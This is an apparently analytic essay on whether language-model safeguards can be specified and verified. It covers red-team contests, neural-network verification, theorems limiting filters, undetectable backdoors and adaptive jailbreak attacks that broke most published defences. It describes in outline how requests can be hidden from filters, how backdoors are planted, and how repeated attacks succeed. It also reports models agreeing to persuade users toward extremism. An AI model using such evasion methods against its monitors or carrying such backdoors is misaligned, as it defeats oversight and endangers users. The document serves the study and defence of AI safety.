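Access control is also a safety property, because an unauthorised read can be detected when the program attempts it. A guarantee that no user will wait forever for a printer is not a safety property, because no finite run can violate it. However long someone has waited, the printer might become free in the next minute. Adding a maximum waiting time of, say, ten minutes would make the guarantee a safety property.

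More surprisingly, secrecy can fail the test. Suppose the policy is that outsiders must learn nothing about a secret number from what a program displays, and the program displays a 7. Whether this reveals anything depends on what the program would have displayed if the secret had been different, and the monitor sees only one run. It can still protect the secret by enforcing a stricter rule that is a safety property, such as the ban on copying to a lower level or, at the extreme, a ban on every run. But a stricter rule also stops some harmless runs, as FORGE does when it blocks an email because of something that only might have influenced it.

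Schneider's result is that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. It cannot enforce all of them, for instance because some require a check that no computer can carry out. The result does not cover monitors that can edit a program's actions, which David and colleagues note can enforce some policies that are not safety properties.

### What counts as helping

A developer could turn the policy "do not help anyone build a biological weapon" into a safety property by fixing a set of forbidden texts and treating the production of any of them as the bad thing. A violation would show in the words written so far, and an output classifier could stop the answer at that point, which is consistent with Schneider's theorem. It is hard to decide which texts belong in the set.

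Even the word "help" is hard to define precisely. An answer helps someone if he can do more with it than without it, so judging it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Secrecy failed Schneider's test because it also requires such a comparison. If a model gives the same textbook paragraph to a beginner and a virologist, it may save the beginner weeks of work and add nothing to what the virologist knows. The user's purpose also matters, and he can lie about it.

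Rules about what a text means pose a further problem. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of rule for a model's inputs and outputs. A syntactic rule concerns the form of a text, such as whether it contains a word from a list, and a computer can always check it. A semantic rule concerns what the text means, such as whether it explains how to commit a crime. Developers mostly want semantic rules and use other language models to apply them. Glukhov and colleagues give two arguments that no such check can be fully reliable.

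The first argument is about programs that a model writes. According to Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. So no checker can always tell whether the code a model produces is malicious. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised machines with unlimited memory, though detecting malicious software is also hard in practice.

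There are two ways around this difficulty, each with a drawback. A checker can reject every program that it cannot prove harmless, but it will then reject many harmless ones. Or a monitor can watch the program run and judge each action as it happens, without predicting anything. That suits an agent whose code runs on a computer the monitor controls, but a chatbot's user can run the code on a machine the monitor doesn't control.

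The second argument applies even to short texts and ordinary computers. A text keeps its meaning when someone encodes it so that only the recipient can read it. If a model can encode its answers in any such way, a checker that sees only the answer can never rule out that a harmless-looking text encodes a forbidden one. To be certain of stopping forbidden texts, it would have to stop every text. A security kernel avoids this problem because it relies on a file's label, which stays the same however someone encodes the contents.

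The proof needs strong assumptions. The model must carry out any rewriting instructions without error, and the checker must treat a text as forbidden if there is any chance that it hides something forbidden. Glukhov and colleagues say that the strict result does not cover checkers that see the request together with the answer, and that they did not consider checkers that read the model's internal numbers. Anthropic's 2026 classifiers use both the request and the internal numbers. The theorem shows that one kind of checker cannot be perfect, but it does not show how often a better kind fails.

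Glukhov and colleagues also argue that a user who knows how the pieces fit together can sometimes assemble a forbidden result from answers that are each permissible, so even a perfect check on single answers would miss it. This is Popek's problem of aggregation. The kernel's designers did not solve it either, but they could leave it out and still have a policy worth enforcing. A developer who wants to prevent help with weapons cannot leave out aggregation and use, because much of the policy concerns them.

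### Deciding what counts as a flaw

In August 2024, 495 people at the DEF CON hacker conference looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and in WildGuard, a second model that filtered its conversations. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), in *To Err is AI*, describe the contest from the judges' side. Nobody can show that a model violates its designers' intent if they have never stated it, so the organisers wrote new documentation for the event, in which they claimed that OLMo suited all common uses and that WildGuard prevented harmful ones. They knew these claims were too ambitious and wanted the hackers to disprove them.

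The hackers submitted 200 reports, most of them about getting past the filter. The judges then had to decide which answers were harmful, and this sometimes depended on the user's intent. If the user had a good reason for wanting the information, refusing might have been the mistake. Laws and customs also differed. For example, some depictions of religious figures are taboo in one culture and celebrated in another.

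The judges changed their criteria during the event. At first they rejected reports of a single harmful answer and wanted evidence of systematic failure, because one failure might be bad luck in a system that everyone expects to fail sometimes. When this discouraged people, they offered $50 for an interesting single case and $500 for a systematic one. By the end of the first day they had received so many single jailbreaks that they stopped paying for them. McGregor and colleagues give no figures for how often the judges disagreed with one another, so the contest shows that the criteria were unsettled but not how much two judges would have differed on the same report.

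A single unauthorised read broke a kernel's policy, so its designers did not have to decide whether to count single failures or only systematic ones. If a developer promises only that its model rarely gives harmful answers, no single conversation can break the promise. In Schneider's terms, a limit on the failure rate is a policy about many runs taken together, so a monitor cannot determine from one run whether the system complies.

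McGregor and colleagues conclude that developers should also document how the whole system performs, because a small change in how its parts fit together can make it unsafe. While reading the reports, the judges discovered that the filter, WildGuard, was more permissive than they had expected. When it detected a harmful request, it passed OLMo an instruction to refuse instead of inserting a refusal itself, and OLMo did not always follow the instruction. The hackers did not know that the filter worked this way.

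Sven Cattell, who led the group that hosted the contest, was blunter in *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, DEF CON Franklin's report on the conference for policymakers. He wrote that the public cannot red-team AI models because the documentation of what they are supposed to do is fragmented. Developers publish "model cards" meant to describe their models, but he thought most of these fail to do so. He wanted developers to start with the uses and restrictions they intend, before listing possible harms. The Almanack itself calls for an end to reliance on "penetrate and patch".

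Cattell shares Schell's complaint about the missing design but not his remedy. He expects language models always to have exploitable flaws, and would be satisfied if every break were "expensive and short lived", which is the aim of layered safeguards. He also admits that the line between good code and malicious code is blurry. Even if developers documented their intentions much better, they might still have trouble saying whether a given program is malicious.

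Researchers who study attacks on machine learning once had a much clearer target. They would change each pixel of an image by at most a small fixed amount, commonly 8/255 of its range, and see whether a classifier gave the wrong answer. Anyone could check both. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that researchers have still not solved this problem after a decade of work. The exact definition allowed researchers to see that their defences were failing, but such a definition does not make a system secure.

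Rando and colleagues argue that with language models, even whether an attack succeeded has become a matter of opinion. Some cases are trivial. If a user asks a model to repeat a harmful sentence that he typed, the output is harmful but nobody has learned anything. Other cases require an expert, for example to judge whether instructions for a bomb would work. In 2026 there was a dispute over whether one finding counted as a jailbreak.

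Many researchers now have another language model judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues list several faults in this method. Some judges count every answer except a refusal as a success for the attacker, even when the content is useless. An attack may also fool the judge along with the model. If a developer's filter resembles the judge, the filter will score well because both make the same mistakes, and a developer who used the judge itself as the filter would get a perfect score.

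A judge's mistakes matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful, and the judge catches all of these but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It flags 1,099 answers in total, so the measured failure rate is about 11 times the true one. People can review the flagged answers and remove the mistakes, but only if they agree on what counts as a mistake.

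Rando and colleagues report an opposing view, that jailbreaks may be a simpler problem than altered images, because an image classifier must be able to give every possible answer in the right context, whereas a safe model must never do certain things in any context. The argument holds for behaviour that is never acceptable, which makes a rule against such behaviour easier to state. It does not cover the cases that troubled the judges at DEF CON, in which the same answer was harmful for one user and useful for another.

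### Specifications, lists and rules about actions

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude set out at length, in ordinary English, how the companies want their models to behave. These documents partly answer Cattell's complaint, since a critic can point to a passage and argue that the model has broken it. A rule can be useful without being mathematical. Courts apply negligence law although no formula defines negligence, and earlier decisions gradually settle the doubtful cases.

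But a rule can be clear enough for people to argue about and still be too vague for a small program to check. Suppose a specification forbids "serious help" with chemical weapons. Most readers would agree that this covers a complete recipe but not a history of the First World War. They might well disagree about a detailed account of how inspectors recognise a weapons factory. A developer can train a classifier on many examples of such cases, as Anthropic does with the constitution for its classifiers. The classifier's judgement then becomes the policy that the system enforces. People have to compare that judgement with the written rule to find where the two differ, and they may not agree on what the written rule requires.

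Narrower rules are easier to state precisely. A developer can decide that the model will not give anyone detailed production methods for any agent on a fixed list. The policy then doesn't depend on the user's purpose or existing knowledge. Exemptions for vetted researchers likewise replace a question about intentions with a label that a program can look up.

A rule of this kind is stricter than the policy people want, as Schneider's monitors often have to be, so it blocks some legitimate requests. Like the list in a DNA synthesiser, it also misses any agent that nobody has added. But the synthesiser compares sequences mechanically, whereas deciding whether a chatbot's answer contains a detailed production method requires the kind of semantic judgement that Glukhov and colleagues consider unreliable.

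The reply is strongest for policies on an agent's actions, because the developer can write these as rules that a program can check. David and colleagues prove that every breach of one of their alignment contracts shows in a finite sequence of actions, so the contracts are safety properties in Schneider's sense. They also show, under stated assumptions, that nobody can always determine in advance whether an agent will attempt something forbidden, but their monitor does not need to predict this.

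Even these policies take more work than they seem to. In David and colleagues' example, a client asks for a test of all subdomains of its website. Someone has to decide whether that includes a subdomain that another company hosts, or one that leads into the client's internal network. If an address that is in scope redirects the agent to a different domain, the contract in the example allows the first request and blocks the second. The client may also want the test to end on a certain date, but the basic form of contract cannot express this. Once people have settled such points, the monitor applies them the same way every time. That is as close as anyone comes to the one-line rule of 1973, and it works because the contract covers where a request goes, not what an allowed message means.

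### How to find out

An experiment could show whether a written policy is precise enough for people to use. The developer would give the policy to several groups of experts who have no contact with one another, and ask each group to judge the same set of conversations. Simple percentages of agreement would be misleading. If two graders each flag 5 per cent of answers at random, they will still agree on 90.5 per cent of them, because most answers get no flag from either. The usual correction compares the observed agreement A with the agreement C that chance would produce:

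κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

For the two random graders, A and C are both 0.905, so κ is 0. κ reaches 1 only if the graders agree every time.

The choice of conversations would matter as much as the formula. Graders will agree about obvious cases under almost any policy, so the set should include borderline ones, especially conversations that attackers produced after the developer finished writing the policy. Some conversations should appear twice with different information about the user, to test how much the verdict depends on who is asking. If κ stayed high on this set, developers and critics could at least count violations the same way, and a claim such as "no universal jailbreak in 2,000 hours" would have a definite meaning. If κ fell sharply, part of any reported success rate would reflect the choice of graders.

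High agreement would still not give a kernel a policy to enforce. Someone would have to write a rule that a program can check from recorded facts, then show that the rule prevents seriously harmful help without blocking most legitimate work. For an agent that orders laboratory supplies, a list of restricted materials and a list of approved buyers might be enough. For a chatbot's prose, the surest rule that Glukhov and colleagues describe is to allow only inputs and outputs approved in advance, which would reduce the model to a large lookup table.

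## Whether any small part of the system can be verified and still judge harm

Even if experts agreed on what counts as harmful help, some part of the system would still have to apply that rule to every request. Anderson's panel wanted that part to be small enough to check completely. A language model already refuses most harmful requests, so developers might hope to find whatever causes the refusals and verify it. Otherwise, they could leave the model alone and verify a separate checker outside it.

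### Why refusals cannot be cut out

Engineers could build a security kernel by finding the routines that checked permissions and moving them out of the operating system. Nobody can do this with a model's refusals, because every request passes through the same layers of the network, and the weights that help the model refuse a question about nerve agents also help it answer one about pesticides. Researchers can disable part of a network and observe that the model stops refusing, which shows that the part matters for the requests they tried. It doesn't show that the part is always invoked, as Anderson required, because the part may not react to every harmful request and the model may be able to produce a harmful answer without it.

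Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, from a network's weights, what procedure the network follows. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* that this is done one input at a time, so the findings are not guaranteed to hold even for similar inputs. They propose a way to extend some findings about a model's attention (how much it draws on each part of the input) to a bounded set of small changes to the input. However, a jailbreak need not resemble any input the researchers examined.

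### What a network verifier proves

A different field, neural-network verification, treats the whole network as a mathematical function and proves statements about its output. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the task as follows, where f is the network, X a set of inputs and ψ the property that its output should have:

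for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds

X is usually a small region around one example. For an image classifier, it might contain every picture that differs from a given photograph of a cat by at most 1/255 in each colour value, and ψ might require the answer "cat" for all of them. There are too many pictures to test individually, so the verifier calculates limits on what the network can output for any picture in the region.

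These limits are often too wide. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, one layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the next layer adds the two results. The output is always 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. A verifier that tracks only the range of each number calculates that both intermediate results lie between −2 and 2, so their sum lies between −4 and 4. This range is correct, but too wide to prove that the output stays below 3. Better verifiers also track how each number depends on the original inputs. If the limits are still too wide, they split the problem into smaller cases. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and for a common type of network the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

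An annual competition tests the verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports 11 teams and 30 sets. The winning tool in 2026 settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

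The largest network that Ladner and colleagues list is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and similar learned numbers). The winner proved all 18 properties in the VGG-16 set, some of which allowed changes to every pixel. VGG-16 is well above the limit of roughly 10 million parameters given in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey that described all current language models as "effectively unverifiable". But the VGG-16 problems date from 2022, and the 27-billion-weight language model in Anthropic's probe example is nearly 200 times larger.

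A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The competition included two image classifiers built as transformers, the type of network used in language models. They had at most 76,000 parameters, and their designers had simplified them to make verification easier. The winner still proved only 123 of 200 properties, although the designers had left out the easiest ones. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. The designers had also removed any properties for which they found a counterexample, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the main track.

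Verifiers are large programs with bugs. In the competition, one tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, another gave 58, and even the winner gave one. In the long term, the organisers want verifiers to supply proofs that other software can check. Two researchers built the second-place tool in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, and it gave no wrong answers. This is some support for the hope that AI can take over the search for proofs.

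Memory is a practical limit on verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin built a test network with about a billion weights, nearly all in one layer. The weights took up about 4 gigabytes, but verifying a batch of 2,048 inputs took about 27 gigabytes. Splitting the work between two processors halved the memory each needed. But in deeper networks this method made the computed bounds much wider, and a second method that kept them exact reduced peak memory by less.

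Even with unlimited memory, a developer would have to say which inputs the proof should cover. Small changes to a picture form a simple region, but the many ways to ask for a weapon do not. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only try inputs and look at the outputs must, in the worst case, try every possible text up to the chosen length. The developer could instead choose a set of texts that has a compact mathematical description, but attackers could use texts outside that set.

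One set of competition problems resembles a safety filter for text. It uses two networks of about 4,000 parameters each, one for recognising when a user asks whether a chatbot is human and one concerning medical questions that a chatbot could answer harmfully. A larger language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box containing all the resulting lists. The verifier then had to prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The best tools settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to the other 662.

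Verifiers can handle a filter of this size, and this one failed most of the tests. Some of the counterexamples may be lists of numbers that no real sentence produces. A successful proof, meanwhile, covers only the lists inside the box, and a new rewording may fall outside it. The proof also relies on the larger language model's translation of sentences into numbers without checking it. The verified part is small because that unverified model does most of the interpretation of the text.

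### Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees

A proof about all inputs might be feasible if researchers understood how the network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this on a very simple task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small one-layer transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so they could also test every one.

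They found that the models attend much more to larger numbers and then copy whichever number gets the most attention. They used this to write proofs of different lengths, measured by the arithmetic needed to check them. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

| Method of proof | Operations needed | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Separate the model into its three main paths | about 34 million | 95.3% |
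| Also simplify what happens inside those paths | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less work than the first. Gross and colleagues showed that if a model is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the inputs that combine them, so the proof only has to check the simpler ones. The third method saves more work by replacing parts of the model with approximations. Nobody knows how the small errors this introduces combine, so the proof has to assume the worst case. As a result, the accuracy it can guarantee falls to 70.2 per cent, although the models are as accurate as before.

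The assumed errors can grow very quickly. One part of the model's calculation is a product of several matrices (tables of numbers), and a simple approximation of the whole product is quite accurate. A proof that approximated each matrix separately and allowed for the worst combination of their errors gave an error limit orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so it guaranteed almost nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, deeper networks will be much harder to verify, and a language model has dozens of layers.

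The guarantee also concerns average accuracy. A model guaranteed to be 95.3 per cent accurate could still be wrong on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and the proof does not identify them. (The true number of errors averaged about 13,000.) This guarantee would be of little help to a developer facing attackers, who look for the inputs on which a model fails.

Later work has produced useful proofs for models that do modular addition (adding as on a clock face) and similar operations. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to doing this for larger models is that people have to write the proofs by hand. The paper explores automating the proofs with a tool that breaks a network's internal numbers into more meaningful components. Even with automatic proofs, refusals would lack the exact specification that addition has.

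### Filters that have less time than the model

If the model itself is too hard to verify, a developer could filter its inputs or outputs. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, prove that such filters have limits, however well designed. Their proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but cannot be solved without a long computation.

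The best-known kind uses repeated squaring. In a small example, the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder on division by 77 after each step. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, and the last is the solution. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Ten squarings give 2 to the power 1,024, and Euler's theorem lets them replace 1,024 with 4, its remainder on division by 6 × 10. The solution is then 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle, the number in place of 77 is hundreds of digits long, and only the maker knows its factors. Everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, and extra processors don't help. Cryptographers believe there is no faster way without the factors, but nobody has proved it.

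A filter cannot recover a harmful request hidden in such a puzzle if it has to decide before it could finish the squarings. Ball and colleagues show that the puzzle can also be made to look random and hidden in an ordinary-looking prompt. They prove that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model, and a source of harmful prompts for it, such that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

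A similar theorem applies to filters on the output, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Here the harm becomes apparent only after more computation than the filter can do, for example when someone carries out a complicated plan that the model wrote. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot make it safe, that developers need access to its weights, and that they must devote at least as many resources to safety as to capability. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) is an earlier version of the paper.

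The theorems limit a filter's running time, whereas Anderson wanted a monitor with little code. A short program can run for a long time, and the program that solves a time-lock puzzle is an example. The theorems therefore do not rule out a filter with little code that runs for as long as the model. But nobody knows how to write a short program that judges what a text means, however long it runs.

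The theorems also establish less about practical filters than the paper's conclusion suggests. They show that filtering fails for some model, which the proof constructs to solve the puzzles and obey the instructions inside them. Ball and colleagues call this model's behaviour "stylized", but argue that an outside body's filter has to work for every model because that body may not know what is inside the model it is filtering. This is a good reason to give regulators access to the weights, but a company that filters its own model only needs a filter that works for that model.

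The theorems also don't give a failure rate, and a filter that cannot be perfect might still stop nearly all the attacks that people attempt. Anthropic's 2026 system falls partly outside the first theorem because its probe reads the model's internal numbers. If the model has worked out a hidden request, the probe may be able to detect it from those numbers without repeating the work. The first theorem also assumes many different harmless prompts, so it does not apply to a service that accepts only a short list of approved questions. Ball and colleagues accept that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

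### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A verifier also has to consider that someone may have tampered with the model. Honeywell could not find the trap door in Multics even after learning how it worked, but a sufficiently patient reader of the code would have found it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some machine-learning models can contain backdoors that even a patient reader would not find.

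In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company returns a model that does well on all the bank's tests. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe two ways to plant a backdoor. The first works for any model and uses digital signatures, which let a computer confirm who sent a message. A bank that can only submit applications and read the decisions will not find any application on which the altered model differs from the original, unless it can break the signature scheme. The second method hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers used at the start. Distinguishing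 the resulting model from an honestly trained one would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve.

Undetectable backdoors would limit verification. Suppose a training method always produced classifiers that no small change to the input could fool, and someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in such a classifier. A small change to any input could then fool the altered classifier, yet no fast test could distinguish it from a sound one. A fast verifier that approved all sound classifiers and rejected all altered ones would be such a test, so it could not exist. A fast verifier could still avoid approving bad networks, but only by failing to approve some good ones, as happens in the competition when a tool runs out of time.

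The second construction covers only simple networks, with one layer of random features or neurons, and nobody has extended the proof to transformers. Corrupting training data also has limits as an attack. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who controls only how the training examples are labelled. If training can teach the model to recognise the attacker's trigger, then a defender can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. But the defender needs about as many examples of the trigger as the attacker used, and a tester who has never seen the trigger has none. The result also doesn't cover an insider who can alter the weights directly.

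A customer may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having the company that trains the model prove it did so correctly, using random numbers the customer supplied. This works if the company only provides computing power, but it is much harder if the customer also relies on the company's expertise. Adding random noise to each input can also help, but only if the customer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. A few more rounds of training may not be enough, because the backdoors based on signatures can survive them.

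### Small checkers for actions

People who want a kernel outside the model can accept nearly all of this, because their checker does not have to interpret text. Verification works best when a few measurements describe the situation and the rule depends only on them. The competition's oldest problems concern ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has about 13,000 parameters and takes five inputs describing the aircraft's situation. Three tools settled all 186 problems, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

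Another set of problems tests neural certificates, the small networks the British programme wants to use to show that a controller will never reach a dangerous state. They have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Unlike the proofs about images, a proof here covers every state within fixed limits. Three tools settled all 12 problems and found that half the certificates were faulty. A small learned component can therefore be verified and still judge danger, provided the mathematical description of the machine it protects is accurate.

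A checker for a software agent's actions can be simpler still, because it needs no neural network. The monitor for an alignment contract compares an address with a list and counts requests. Engineers have verified much more complicated software, such as the seL4 kernel. The filtering theorems are no obstacle to this monitor, because a request to a forbidden address is forbidden whatever puzzle it contains. A backdoor in the model also cannot change the list.

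The protection this gives depends on how much of the possible harm lies in the action itself. Suppose a company uses an agent to write software. A verified checker can prevent the agent from sending code anywhere except the company's repository or releasing it without a named employee's approval. The checker cannot detect a trap door in the code. The employee has to judge whether there is one, and she has no verified tool to help her unless someone has written an exact specification of what the code should do.

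## Whether patching makes models harder to break

A developer who cannot verify a model or its filters has to keep repairing them. Schell thought that repeated repairs did not make a system harder to break, partly because new attackers kept finding new holes. Developers who rely on layered safeguards believe that each round of repair makes the next jailbreak harder. Several groups had measured this by 2026, and their results look contradictory. Determined attackers broke nearly every defence they tried, but 1,500 combinations of mostly public techniques produced no universal jailbreak on two of the leading models.

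### What a repair changes

Suppose an intruder can break into a program by entering a name longer than the program has room for. The programmer adds a line that rejects names that are too long. Every attack that depended on an over-long name now fails, whatever the name contains. Such repairs can still go wrong, as Honeywell's did, but the programmer can read the code and work out which attacks a repair stops.

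After training a model further to repair a weakness, a developer can only find out how far the repair reaches by testing, and the results are hard to interpret because the same jailbreak may work once and fail the next time. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) replayed the inputs from 62 successful attacks on three models, sending each set to the same model three more times. Only 67 per cent of the replays succeeded, although nobody had tried to repair the models. Stricter scoring of the replays may explain some of the failures. A single failed replay after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair worked. If a third of replays fail anyway, even three failures in a row would happen about 4 per cent of the time without any repair.

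Jain and colleagues also measured how widely one simple fix worked. They added a paragraph to the models' instructions, telling them to trust the original task over later additions that contradicted it. Across six test scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 41 to 26 per cent. In two scenarios where attackers falsely claimed authority, successes fell from 23 of 90 attacks to none. But in a scenario where the model had to keep a password secret, 18 of 45 attacks succeeded both before and after the change. A software patch for one flaw would not be expected to fix a different one either, but Jain and colleagues had to run 540 simulated attacks to find out which flaws their paragraph had fixed.

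Repairs may work more broadly when the harmful request is undisguised. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes tests in which leading models agreed, with no jailbreak, to try to persuade simulated users of harmful ideas such as extremism. FAR.AI reported this to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Later versions of their models attempted such persuasion far less often, with the rate falling by more than 50 percentage points in some cases. The companies had also changed other things between versions, so the report may not have been the only cause.

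Developers also have to watch how many harmless requests a retrained model refuses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives figures for biology questions, which OpenAI put to the models without their usual monitors.

| Model | Safe responses to severely harmful requests | Harmless requests not wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 91.7% |
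| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 98.9% |

GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5.2 but refused twice as many harmless requests. GPT-5.5 kept nearly all of the safety improvement and refused far fewer harmless requests, so a developer can sometimes reduce both unsafe responses and mistaken refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly less safe than GPT-5.5 and much less likely to refuse harmless work. To prevent its use in cyberattacks, OpenAI relied more on safeguards outside the model, which it says block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. These safeguards also stop some legitimate users, whom OpenAI invites to try again with a less capable model.

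An outside test was less favourable on biology. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model responded correctly to 99 per cent of safe prompts but refused only 66 per cent of those SecureBio classed as high-risk, whereas the best systems refuse over 90 per cent. The other third got past the model without a jailbreak. OpenAI and SecureBio may disagree about which questions are dangerous. If so, part of the gap comes from OpenAI's policy, and patching against jailbreaks would not close that part.

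### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

The strongest evidence against the value of patching comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at USENIX Security in 2026. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defence they face, to test 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero, but in the new tests most failed more than 90 per cent of the time.

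Three of the defences added or improved instructions in the prompt. Two of these let through as few as 1 per cent of the attacks in a standard collection, but adaptive attacks succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time against all three. Another three defences trained the model on examples of attacks, which is the nearest equivalent to patching. One of these had a reported attack success rate of 2 per cent, which Nasr and colleagues raised to 96 per cent. Their attacks always succeeded against the other two.

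Four defences used a separate detector to screen the model's inputs or outputs. The best of these missed 71 per cent of adaptive attacks, and the other three missed over 90 per cent. Many of the successful inputs looked harmless, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked many ordinary ones. The last two defences relied on a check that the attacker was not supposed to know about. Attacks on one of them succeeded 76 per cent of the time without knowledge of the check and 95 per cent with it.

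Nasr and colleagues think the original tests failed because they used fixed lists of old attacks, or automated attacks that nobody had adapted to the defence. A model can learn to resist the examples on such a list without learning to resist anything else. Researchers had already seen this with image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of altered images did not protect against new ones. Training gave meaningful protection only when researchers kept generating new attacks against the classifier as it trained, and then only against the kinds of attack they generated.

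People were better attackers than programs. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants, who together broke every defence. On a subset of cases that both people and an automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, and at least one participant succeeded in every case. That comparison somewhat favours the people, because only one of them had to succeed.

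These results refute the claims of near-zero success, but they don't show that the defences were worthless. Nasr and colleagues allowed themselves large computing resources and explicitly did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break, so one that took a day to break would count the same as one that took a minute. Most of the 12 defences were research proposals tested one at a time, not the full set of protections that a large company puts around its own model. Nasr and colleagues say that combining several detectors did not stop their attacks, but they still recommend detectors to block unsophisticated attackers.

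Testing each attack only once can mislead a developer in a similar way. In Jain and colleagues' benchmark, one language model attacks another in 21 scenarios, for example by trying to get an undeserved high score for a supplier that the other model is assessing. The attacker has 15 attempts. It sees each reply and can change its approach, while the defending model starts afresh every time. Three models took both roles in 945 contests. On the first attempt, attackers never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro 1 per cent of the time. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded in 7.9, 9.5 and 16.8 per cent of contests respectively, and the rate was still rising at the fifteenth. (The version listed by the ICML machine-learning conference, also by Jain and colleagues, gives a range of 8.3 to 19.0 per cent.)

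Repetition alone could explain much of this increase. If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts will succeed about 14 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99^15 ≈ 0.14). Each model faced only 315 first attempts, so a true success rate of nearly 1 per cent could still have produced no successes among them.

A smaller experiment, on three of the scenarios, shows that the attacker also learned. It won 13 of 36 contests when it could see its earlier attempts and the replies, but none of 36 when it had the same number of attempts without that history. When the defending model could remember the earlier attempts, the attacker's success rate fell from 57 to 31 per cent. This supports monitoring an account over many conversations instead of judging each message alone, provided the attacker keeps using the same account.

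### 1,500 attacks on four models

FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 is the best evidence that some defences now work against more than a fixed list of attacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly from research papers, public code and online forums. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They tried all 1,500 on the leading models of four companies, using requests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological, and explosive weapons.

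Each attack first had to work on at least four of eight requests in one of these five domains, and then on 12 of another 24. Timm and colleagues tried the attacks that passed both tests on all 72 requests in the domain, and called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 per cent.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
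|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

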